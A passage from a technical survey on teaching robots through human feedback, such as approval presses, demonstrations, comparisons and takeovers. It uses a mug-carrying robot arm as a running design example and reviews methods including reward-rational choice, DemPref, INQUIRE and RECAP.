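Loftin and colleagues found that some trainers stay silent after a right action and others after a wrong one. *Learning Something from Nothing* recommends that learners treat feedback, including its absence, as a category and not as a number. But an engineer following this recommendation still can't tell which category a particular silence belongs to, because the log looks the same whether the trainer deliberately withheld feedback or had left the room.

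Telling people what silence means may not help. In Cederborg and colleagues' experiment, people gave worse feedback when told that Pac-Man would take silence as approval. However, their instructions also set a stricter standard for praise, which may have caused the drop in quality. They were to press "correct" only when sure that a move was the best one, while people told that silence meant criticism were to press it for any reasonably good move. For a home robot, the safest default is to learn nothing from silence. An engineer who wants more data can add a "fine, carry on" button.

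Delay is easier to deal with, at least when the robot can pause after each movement until the teacher has had time to react. In faster tasks, the teacher could control the speed. The Tetris interface in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, by Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), let people slow the falling pieces or pause the game.

The software also has to keep every press. When people sent Sophie several rewards during one action, the learner received only the last. Under that rule, if an owner pressed minus and then hit plus by mistake, the software would silently discard the minus and the arm would learn the opposite of what the owner meant.

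### Judging a movement or a whole attempt

If the owner judges each movement, the interface has to show which movement they are judging. If they judge whole attempts, it should help them remember how they scored earlier ones. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) displays four earlier attempts and their scores beside the new attempt. Two have a predicted score similar to the new attempt's, and two follow a similar path. People can revise the old scores or skip an attempt they find hard to judge. In a very small test with a simulated button-pressing robot, about 300 scores were enough to train a good policy.

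People can also rate shorter stretches. When eight people did this for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), the robot learned almost as well from their ratings as from simulated ones.

When the robot's owner compares two of its attempts, a slider lets them show how strongly they prefer one. In the user studies for *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), ten slider answers predicted people's later answers better than ten ordinary choices did. But people also gave those later answers with a slider, which may have favoured that method.

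The owner of the mug arm can judge its route one movement at a time, but needs to see the whole run to judge whether it took too long. These should be separate questions on the screen. With one button for both, the robot might count a minus at the end of a slow run against the last movement, even though that movement put the mug safely in the rack.

### What the robot shows the teacher

Showing people where the robot is unsure seems sensible, so that they can help it there. Li and colleagues tested this with 51 people who trained a TAMER learner to play Tetris. One group saw a bar showing the learner's uncertainty about each move, another saw how many lines it had cleared in each game, and a third saw neither.

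| Display | Feedback, compared with no display | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 926.5 |
| Uncertainty | 390% more | 645.1 |
| Performance | 165% more | 1,241.8 |

Both displays led to significantly more feedback, but the differences in lines cleared were not significant. Li and colleagues suggest that people tried to improve whatever the display measured. The uncertainty bar depended on how close the current position was to positions that had already received feedback, so any feedback would lower it, right or wrong. A better measure of uncertainty might have been more effective.

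The robot can also show what it plans to do next. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page gives the robot's gaze as an example. A robot arm could draw its planned path on a screen, which would give the owner time to object before it moves the mug.

Such cues can mislead people when they suggest learning that isn't happening. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers and compared how often each robot updated what it had learned with how often it appeared to do so. In some studies, scripted gaze or movements led people to exaggerate or retime their demonstrations, although the robot was learning nothing. If the mug arm nods after a press, the nod should mean that it has stored the press. It needs a different cue to show that its plan has changed, particularly if it only updates the plan overnight.

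It may be more useful to let people inspect what the robot has learned and correct it. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes a system that shows people what it has learned through a narrated demonstration, the same way they teach it. Of 20 users, 18 found it easy to correct. Most had time for only one round of corrections, but the programs' completeness rose by an average of about 17%. The mug arm could do the same by saying "I go round the laptop because you told me to keep liquids away from it" as it draws the route.

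### How quickly the robot responds

When people could see the whole map, they found a two-second delay the most frustrating of four responses to their instructions. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in a Minecraft maze that people could see only part of. Twenty-four people guided learners through a maze without hazards, and 30 guided them through one where stepping in water ended the attempt.

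The delay bothered people much less in these mazes, and in the one with water it was the least frustrating option. They may have welcomed the time to think, although the delay made training take longer there. People consistently gave the worst ratings to a learner that obeyed only 60% of the time. When explaining their frustration, they mentioned obedience most often, followed closely by speed of response in the maze with water.

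For a robot arm near a laptop, these results favour acknowledging an instruction immediately and then pausing briefly before moving. If the arm has to refuse because its path is blocked, it should say so. An owner who sees it do something else without explanation may conclude that the button doesn't work.

### Briefing and practice

People given the same instructions can still mean different things by the same score. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people watched a robot play Set, a card game in which the player looks for three cards that match according to certain rules. They scored each attempt from 1 to 10, but the researchers didn't tell them how to score a partly correct answer. Nine people gave credit only for how many cards belonged to the right answer, seven only for how many matching rules the cards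 obeyed, and 20 for both.

The researchers modelled each person's way of scoring and used it to train a separate simulated learner. The learners then found the right answer on between 3.2% and 100% of new boards. Familiarity with machine learning, or with the game, made no significant difference to how well a person's scoring worked. The simulation exaggerates how consistent real teachers are, because it applied each person's modelled rule to millions of boards, but it shows that a learner trained with a sensible scoring rule can still perform badly.

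The briefing should therefore tell people how to score partial success, and the engineer should first check that the learner can learn from scores given that way. Knox and colleagues' results are weak evidence that the briefing should also tell people to give feedback often.

Practice can expose misunderstandings before they affect the robot. Cederborg and colleagues let people play Pac-Man for five minutes, then had them judge a practice video and discarded those judgments. The mug arm's owner could start by judging a few recorded movements. If the owner presses plus for a movement that crosses the keyboard, the interface can display a question about what they meant.

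### A specification for the mug arm

Suppose the arm stops at three turning points on each run. At each stop, the screen first highlights the movement the arm has just finished, and for two seconds only the plus, minus and encouragement buttons work. It then draws the next planned movement, and for another two seconds only the direction buttons work. This adds 12 seconds to a run, but it means the owner can't use the plus button to say "yes, go there next". The stop and undo buttons always work, and the owner can push the arm at any time.

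| Control | What the owner means | Immediate response | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus or minus | "That movement was right" or "wrong" | The movement turns green or red on the screen | Adds 1 to the movement's approval count in that situation, or subtracts 1 |
| Left, right, higher or slower | "Do this next" | The screen redraws the path, and the arm follows it a second later | None; the instruction applies once |
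| Push on the forearm | "This part of the path should be further this way" | The arm gives way and bends its path | Changes the weight of the feature that the push affected most |
| Grip held while leading the arm | "Do the task like this" | A recording light comes on | Stores the path and re-estimates the feature weights |
| "Keep away", then a tap on an object | "Never carry liquid over this" | The screen shades the area around the object | Adds a limit that practice cannot change |
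| Encouragement | "Keep going" | The arm chimes | None |
| Stop | "Stop moving" | The arm freezes, and the owner can lead it away by hand | None, unless the owner then gives a reason |
| Undo | "I didn't mean that" | The screen names the deleted entry | Deletes the entry and recalculates |
| "Good run", "bad run" or "skip" at the end | A judgement of the whole attempt | The screen shows earlier runs for comparison | Stores a score for the run, without changing any movement's count |
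| No press | Nothing | The arm carries on | None |

The software counts approval the same way as Advise, the algorithm that treats approval as evidence about the right action, so an accidental minus cancels one earlier plus unless the owner undoes it. It counts only one press per stop, so three quick presses have the same effect as one.

If the owner says "left" and likes the result, they press plus at the next stop to make the arm more likely to repeat the movement. This takes an extra press, but it prevents the arm from learning to repeat a one-off instruction.

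According to the briefing, the owner should judge each movement by how they want the finished task to look, even if the movement is better than last time. A route that crosses a corner of the laptop should get a minus from the start. The main display counts the runs in which the mug reached the rack without crossing the laptop or spilling. If it counted every delivered mug, the owner might start approving risky shortcuts.

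Nobody has tested this combination of controls. Ten rows may be too many for an owner who only wants the robot to put away a mug, so the first version could show only plus, minus, the direction buttons, stop and undo, and reveal the others when the owner needs them.

### Signs that people are using a control for something else

The software should record every press with its time, the movement on the screen and any press it rejected. Several patterns would suggest that the owner means something other than what the table says:

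- **Plus presses while the screen shows the next movement.** The owner probably wants to approve the plan or choose the next action. In Sophie's Kitchen, the equivalent was praise for a bowl that Sophie hadn't touched.
- **Mostly plus presses while most runs fail.** If 70% of presses are positive but the mug crosses the laptop in eight runs out of ten, the owner may be encouraging the arm. A more visible encouragement button could help.
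- **A control that people try early and then abandon.** Sophie's trainers stopped giving object rewards when they noticed that these had no special effect. The owner may have decided that the control is broken.
- **Several quick presses in a row.** The owner may want to say "very good", or may think the arm missed the first press. A clearer acknowledgement is the cheaper fix to try first.
- **Presses that follow a meter on the screen.** If feedback stops whenever a bar reaches its target, the owner may be working on the bar and not on the task.
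- **Different answers to the same recording.** Some disagreement is normal, since people in Yu and colleagues' study changed about a quarter of their good-or-bad answers. A sudden increase suggests that the owner's standards or reading of the buttons has changed.
- **Stop presses when the mug is nowhere near the laptop.** The owner may need time to think, in which case a pause button would keep real emergencies distinct in the log.

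None of these patterns proves what the owner meant. A run of plus presses during failures could also come from someone who doesn't mind the mug crossing a closed laptop. The software should replay one of the movements and ask the owner about it before discarding or reinterpreting the data.

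## Combining several kinds of teaching in one learner

Over a week, the owner of the mug arm might lead it round the laptop once, press minus when it crosses the keyboard, push its forearm and pick the better of two recorded runs. The control panel specified above would store these signals separately, as counts for movements, weights for features and scores for whole runs. The arm would then have no rule for choosing when the counts and weights favour different routes.

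### Every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one rule for all these signals. They treat whatever the teacher does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people choose an option more often when it implies behaviour with a higher reward:

P(c | r, C) = e^(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β r(ψ(c′)))

C is the set of options, c is the one the teacher chose, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The candidate reward function r gives the total reward of a run. Button presses and sentences have no reward themselves, so the grounding function ψ maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. If an option fits several runs, the formula uses their average reward. β is the teacher's reliability. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and when β is large the teacher almost always chooses the best option.

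For the mug arm, the options and their meanings are:

| Signal | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the owner could have shown | That path |
| Preference comparison | The two recorded runs | That run |
| Push on the forearm | Every push the owner could have given | The planned path, bent to fit the push |
| Stop button | Press it or leave it alone | Standing still from then on, or finishing the run |
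| "Keep away from the laptop" | Every sentence the owner might have said | Any path that fits the sentence |
| Plus or minus | The two buttons | What the arm did, or what the owner expected |

The set of options affects what the arm learns. Standing still is one way to keep away from the laptop, but an owner who wanted that would probably have said "don't move". Because the formula compares the sentence with the alternatives, the arm can infer that the owner still wants the mug in the rack.

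### Comparisons and approval as special cases

In a preference comparison there are only two options, A and B, and the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = e^(β r(A)) / (e^(β r(A)) + e^(β r(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The probability of preferring one run to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. With β at 1, a person prefers a run whose reward is 3 points higher about 95% of the time.

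Approval has the same form. Plus stands for the run the arm has just made, and minus stands for the run the owner expected:

P(plus) = e^(β r(actual run)) / (e^(β r(actual run)) + e^(β r(expected run)))

Jeon and colleagues chose this version because, in studies, people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. A press therefore compares the arm's run with the run the owner expected, and the arm has data on only its own. If the arm does exactly what the owner expected, plus and minus are equally likely whatever the reward is, so the arm learns nothing from the press.

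### Two signals, one belief

Suppose path A goes round the laptop and path B goes over it. The arm doesn't know whether the laptop matters to its owner, and starts with even odds. The returns are:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop matters | 2 | 0 |
| It doesn't matter | 1 | 2 |

The owner demonstrates A. With β at 1, an owner who cares about the laptop would do this with probability e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88, and one who doesn't care would do it with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.27. By Bayes' rule, the arm's belief that the laptop matters rises from 0.5 to

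0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77.

The next day the arm tries B and the owner presses minus. If the arm assumes that the owner expected A, it treats the press as a choice of A over B, with the same two probabilities. The odds that the laptop matters then rise from about 3.3 to 1 after the demonstration to 10.7 to 1, a belief of 0.91.

The same multiplication works for any mixture of signals, each with its own β, and their order doesn't matter. It assumes that each signal is separate evidence. Three quick minus presses for one crossing probably express one opinion, but counting them separately would take the belief from 0.5 to 0.97.

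A stop press can be stronger evidence than a demonstration. If the arm stops before reaching the laptop, the run is worth 0 whether or not the owner cares about the laptop. For an owner who cares, letting the arm cross over it is also worth 0, so they press stop half the time. An owner who doesn't care would lose a return of 2 by pressing, so they press only 12% of the time. A stop press therefore raises the probability that the owner cares from 0.5 to 0.81. This assumes the laptop is the only reason to stop the arm, but the owner may have wanted to answer the phone.

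Approval and disapproval depend on a guess about what the owner expected. The arm might assume that the owner wanted it to cross the laptop more slowly. A slow crossing keeps the mug over the keys for longer, so it could be worth −2 if the laptop matters and 1 if it doesn't. Starting from the 0.77 that followed the demonstration, a minus for path B then has these effects:

| What the arm assumes the owner expected | Return if the laptop matters | Return if it doesn't | Belief after the minus |
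|---|---|---|---|
| Going round | 2 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Crossing more slowly | −2 | 1 | 0.59 |

In the last row, a minus for crossing the laptop lowers the arm's belief that the laptop matters. A second minus would lower it to 0.39.

### Options the teacher never had

The arm can also be wrong about what its owner could have demonstrated. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also has a cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a taste for flashy packaging.

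They tested such mistakes in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own set of options, and the robot inferred the reward using a different set. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set:

| Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best path? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
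| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was 0 in every row, so a wrong set often did no harm. Sometimes it helped by luck, which is why some averages are negative. The last row is much worse because the path the person shows may be the worst one in the robot's set, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

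For example, suppose a cable on the desk stops the owner from leading the arm round the laptop, and the camera doesn't show the cable. The owner can only cross quickly or slowly, and crosses quickly to limit the risk. If the arm starts with a probability of 0.5 that the laptop matters, it would raise this to 0.55 if it had data on the cable, but lowers it to 0.14 if it models the owner as choosing between going round and crossing quickly.

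Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large set of options. In this example, adding the slow crossing to the arm's set hardly helps. It raises the belief only to 0.17, because the set still wrongly includes the way round. They also suggest that the robot could check its assumptions with the person, for example by asking, "Could you have gone round?" If the owner demonstrates something outside the assumed set, that at least shows the set is wrong, and the arm should fall back on a safe routine.

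### How far to trust each signal

Steering an arm with a joystick is harder than picking the better of two videos, so a learner may need a low β for a person's demonstrations and a high one for the same person's comparisons. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), earlier work often used the same β for every signal or left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

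In the example with paths A and B, the assumed β determines how much one careless demonstration can do. Each figure below is the belief that the laptop matters, starting from even odds:

| Assumed β | After a demonstration of going round | After a careless demonstration of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.003 |

Ghosal and colleagues proved that when a person makes a bad choice, the true reward looks exponentially less likely as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the robot assumes. Setting β too low is therefore safer than setting it too high, although the arm then needs more teaching.

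Their remedy is to measure β first. In simulated grids, the robot asked for five responses to each of four known reward functions, fitted β to those 20 responses, then used that value to learn an unknown reward. When feedback was very noisy, fitting β worked much better than assuming β = 1. It also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixed on the most intense moments of a run, but not when they were too optimistic about outcomes.

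Seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons in a similar grid, where slippery controls made demonstrating hard. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference to what it learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose which of the two to ask for.

The mug arm could use a short practice round to measure β for comparisons. Suppose the owner follows an on-screen instruction to pretend that only a red book matters, then compares pairs of runs whose returns differ by 2. If the owner picks the better run nine times in ten, β is ln(9) / 2, or about 1.1. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to get people to judge by a reward function that isn't their own.

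### Judgements that depend on more than total reward

Approval also depends on how the robot behaved before, and a model that always assumes the same expected run cannot represent this. Suppose clipping the laptop's corner is worth 1 if the laptop matters and 1.5 if it doesn't. The arm has been crossing the whole keyboard, and the owner presses plus when it clips only the corner for the first time. The arm's belief that the laptop matters rises from 0.5 to 0.66 if it assumes the owner expected another full crossing, but falls to 0.30 if it assumes the owner expected it to go around.

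The model can therefore handle praise for progress if the expected run changes with the arm's recent behaviour. This only partly solves the problem because the arm still can't observe what its owner expects, and people who trained virtual dogs only partly followed this pattern.

Comparisons have a similar problem. In later work on models of human preference, Knox and colleagues argue that people judge a clip by how far its moves depart from the best ones available, rather than by its total reward. For example, two short clips might each show two moves, with a reward of −1 per move. In the first, the mug starts two cells from the rack and moves two cells further away. In the second, it starts six cells away and moves two cells closer. Both clips total −2, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one, but most people would surely prefer the second.

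Advantage explains that preference. Each wrong move uses one step and adds another to the distance left, so its advantage compared with the best route is −2. The advantages total −4 in the first clip and 0 in the second. If people choose by these totals with β = 1, they prefer the second clip 98% of the time. A learner that treats such choices as evidence about reward will learn which moves are right for the rack's present position, so it may do badly when somebody moves the rack.

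One remedy is to compare whole runs that start from the same point. The difference between two runs' totals is then the same whether the owner adds up rewards or advantages. This holds exactly if moves have predictable results and there is no discounting. For the mug arm, the screen should show complete trips to the rack instead of clips from different parts of the desk.

### Demonstrations first, questions afterwards

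A learner that can use several signals can also decide which to ask for. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes DemPref, a method that uses two signals in a fixed order. The robot first estimates the reward roughly from demonstrations, then refines the estimate with preference comparisons.

An earlier way of choosing comparisons sometimes produced uninformative questions and ignored how hard they were to answer. Bıyık and colleagues instead have the robot weigh what it would learn from a correct answer against the person's ability to answer confidently. On the desk, the arm learns about 0.3 bits from a comparison of paths A and B if it starts with even odds. It learns almost nothing from a comparison of two detours that differ by a centimetre, because the owner can't tell them apart. The researchers' method also includes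 a stopping rule. In DemPref, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes it, the robot stops asking once further questions are no longer worth it.

More answers can make a robot perform worse if its model lacks a feature that matters. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) simulated 500 people who each taught a robot arm with one demonstration and ten comparisons. When DemPref lacked one of the three features that mattered, its performance fell as the comparisons accumulated, because it fitted every answer using only the other two. Mehta and Losey's method, which combines the same signals, did better in that case.

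Jeon and colleagues tested this order by letting a simulated robot ask for whichever signal it expected to learn most from. It chose demonstrations early on and comparisons later, as DemPref does. But Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative from the start if the person is unreliable, even when β is the same for both signals. An unreliable demonstrator chooses among a huge number of paths, many of which give the robot little information. In a comparison, the robot picks the two options, so it can choose a pair that helps it distinguish between its hypotheses.

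### INQUIRE: choosing what kind of question to ask

In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023) built a learner that decides at every step whether to ask for a demonstration, a correction, a preference comparison, or a yes or no about one run. It samples possible paths, calculates how much information each kind of question should give, and asks the one that should give the most.

The designer can also give each kind of question a cost. Fitzgerald and colleagues used 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no question, and divided the expected information by the logarithm of the cost. The logarithm reduces the effect of the cost differences, so although a demonstration costs four times as much as a yes-or-no question, INQUIRE chooses the demonstration once its expected information is 1.9 times as great.

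The tests of INQUIRE covered four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. When the teacher's effort was not counted, INQUIRE usually selected one demonstration and then almost only comparisons. In the problem where demonstrations were unavailable, it selected 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. It selected many more yes-or-no judgements when these were counted as requiring less effort. In these tests, approval and disapproval were useful mainly because they took the teacher little effort.

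INQUIRE performed better on average across the problems than DemPref and learners that used a single kind of signal. Its lead was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, where a second demonstration would mostly repeat the first.

It also needs no guess about what the teacher expected, because its formula treats a "no" as a choice of any other path. With the three paths on the desk (round, quickly across and slowly across), a minus for the quick crossing would raise the arm's belief from 0.77 to 0.87. The correct guess about what the owner expected gave 0.91, and the wrong guess gave 0.59.

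The simulated teacher never made mistakes, and INQUIRE used the same high β of 20 for every kind of question. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that real teachers' errors differ by signal. A poor demonstration may still complete the task, whereas a mistaken yes or no can mean the opposite of what the teacher intended. The costs were also only examples, so an engineer would need to measure them for the people who will teach the robot.

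### Six signals in ten simulated environments

Adding more kinds of signal doesn't always help. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which score a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

The ten environments included walking and swimming bodies, a robot-arm task and driving. For each kind of signal, the researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 examples, then trained a learner on the rewards that model predicted. Descriptions and comparisons between groups generally gave the best results, though demonstrations worked best in the swimming task. Ordinary comparisons, the usual choice in this field, had no general advantage. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect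 from real people, because someone has to present a group of situations in a form that a person can score.

They then combined all six reward models, either by averaging the models' predictions or by giving more weight to the more certain ones. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination matched the best single signal. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single signal, and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that a well-chosen subset would beat all six together.

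The disappointing result in Walker2d came from averaging, whereas Jeon and colleagues' formula multiplies probabilities, so the result doesn't count against the formula. A plain average gives each of the six models equal weight, however little it has learned. Multiplication gives more influence to stronger evidence, but also to a signal whose β is too high. The simulation added simple random errors to the feedback, so it doesn't show how well either approach works when people's standards change.

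A reward model's accuracy does not always predict how well the learner performs. In the Ant environment, the model's predictions correlated closely with the true reward, but the learner did not perform well. In Humanoid, some learners came close to expert level even though the predictions matched the true reward poorly. The robot's behavior is therefore a better test of a combination of teaching methods than the accuracy of the reward model.

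### RECAP: labels for runs, people for actions

Inferring one reward from everything is not the only way to combine signals. Amin and colleagues call the method behind their espresso-making robot RECAP, and it uses each signal for a different job. Success labels train the value network, while demonstrations and takeovers supply actions to copy. The network's predictions, V, then determine which of the robot's own actions get a positive tag, through an advantage calculated over several steps:

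A = rewards over those steps + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the mug arm has about 40 steps left, so V is −40. It turns towards the laptop, and five steps later V is −60, because runs that went this way tended to fail. Each step has a reward of −1, so the advantage is −5 − 60 + 40 = −25, and the turn gets a negative tag. If the arm goes round instead and V rises to −30, the advantage is +5 and the tag is positive. (RECAP sets the threshold between the two separately for each task. Here it is zero.)

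A slow, careful takeover might leave V at −38, which gives an advantage of −3. It still gets a positive tag because RECAP gives one to every takeover. This is much like giving takeovers a very high β, and it carries the same risk if the person corrects badly.

The owner conveys concern for the laptop mainly through the success label. If the owner marks every delivered mug as a success, the value network will learn to rate the short route over the keyboard highly, and the crossing may get positive tags.

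In two of RECAP's experiments, the robot learned the basics from demonstrations, and after that people only judged its finished runs. In one, two rounds of practice at folding T-shirts and shorts raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. In the other, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way, but after two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. Such judgements can therefore remove a specific fault without anyone demonstrating the remedy, provided the robot sometimes gets it right by itself.

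Assembling boxes took more help. Each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, but after the second it was twice the original figure. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the takeovers from the effect of the labels.

RECAP still needs people to label runs, take over and reset the scene. It also explores little and relies on random variation and takeovers to find new solutions.

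### What came after RECAP

Other groups have kept the basic design. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoids that work in shops and, like RECAP, tags every human correction as positive. *SimPT* (2026) identifies a weakness in the other tags. The value network scores the same runs it trained on, so it may have partly memorised them. A refined method of assigning tags raised success in simulation from 76.5% to 79.4%, with 1,400 trials for each version. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

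*RePO-VLA* (2026) collects corrections by deliberately putting the robot into bad situations, such as a slipped or displaced object. RECAP's data come mostly from ordinary attempts, in which severe failures are less common. The paper compares the two with equal amounts of recovery data and describes the results as complementary. For the mug arm, RePO-VLA's method would mean starting some practice runs with an empty mug already above a cardboard laptop.

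*Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (Physical Intelligence, March 2026) attaches a small reinforcement learning policy to the large model and trains only that policy. The robot adapts within a few hours and performs the most precise stages of a task up to three times faster.

The other system, π0.7, puts each run's speed, quality score and mistake labels into the model's prompt. When the robot is working, Ai and colleagues ask for a fast, high-quality run without mistakes. The training data include runs by specialised models that had already improved through reinforcement learning. Without further training on a particular task, π0.7 performs about as well as those models on jobs such as making espresso.

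*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gives people the smallest role after the initial training. Its robots first learn from demonstrations and takeovers. After that, people only mark each run as a success or failure and reset the scene. To find where the policy needs practice, the system takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of a failed run and searches the successful runs for similar moments. It then trains the policy more heavily on what the robots did in those moments.

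Success rates on five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% with the largest group of robots used for each task. On a phone-packaging task, learning from 96 robots raised the rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers tested the policies on robots that had collected none of the training data.

This method needs successful runs that resemble the failures, and a large fleet produces them quickly. A single mug arm would need more than three months to collect what 96 robots collect in a day. Until then, a push or one more demonstration would teach the arm faster what to do beside the laptop.
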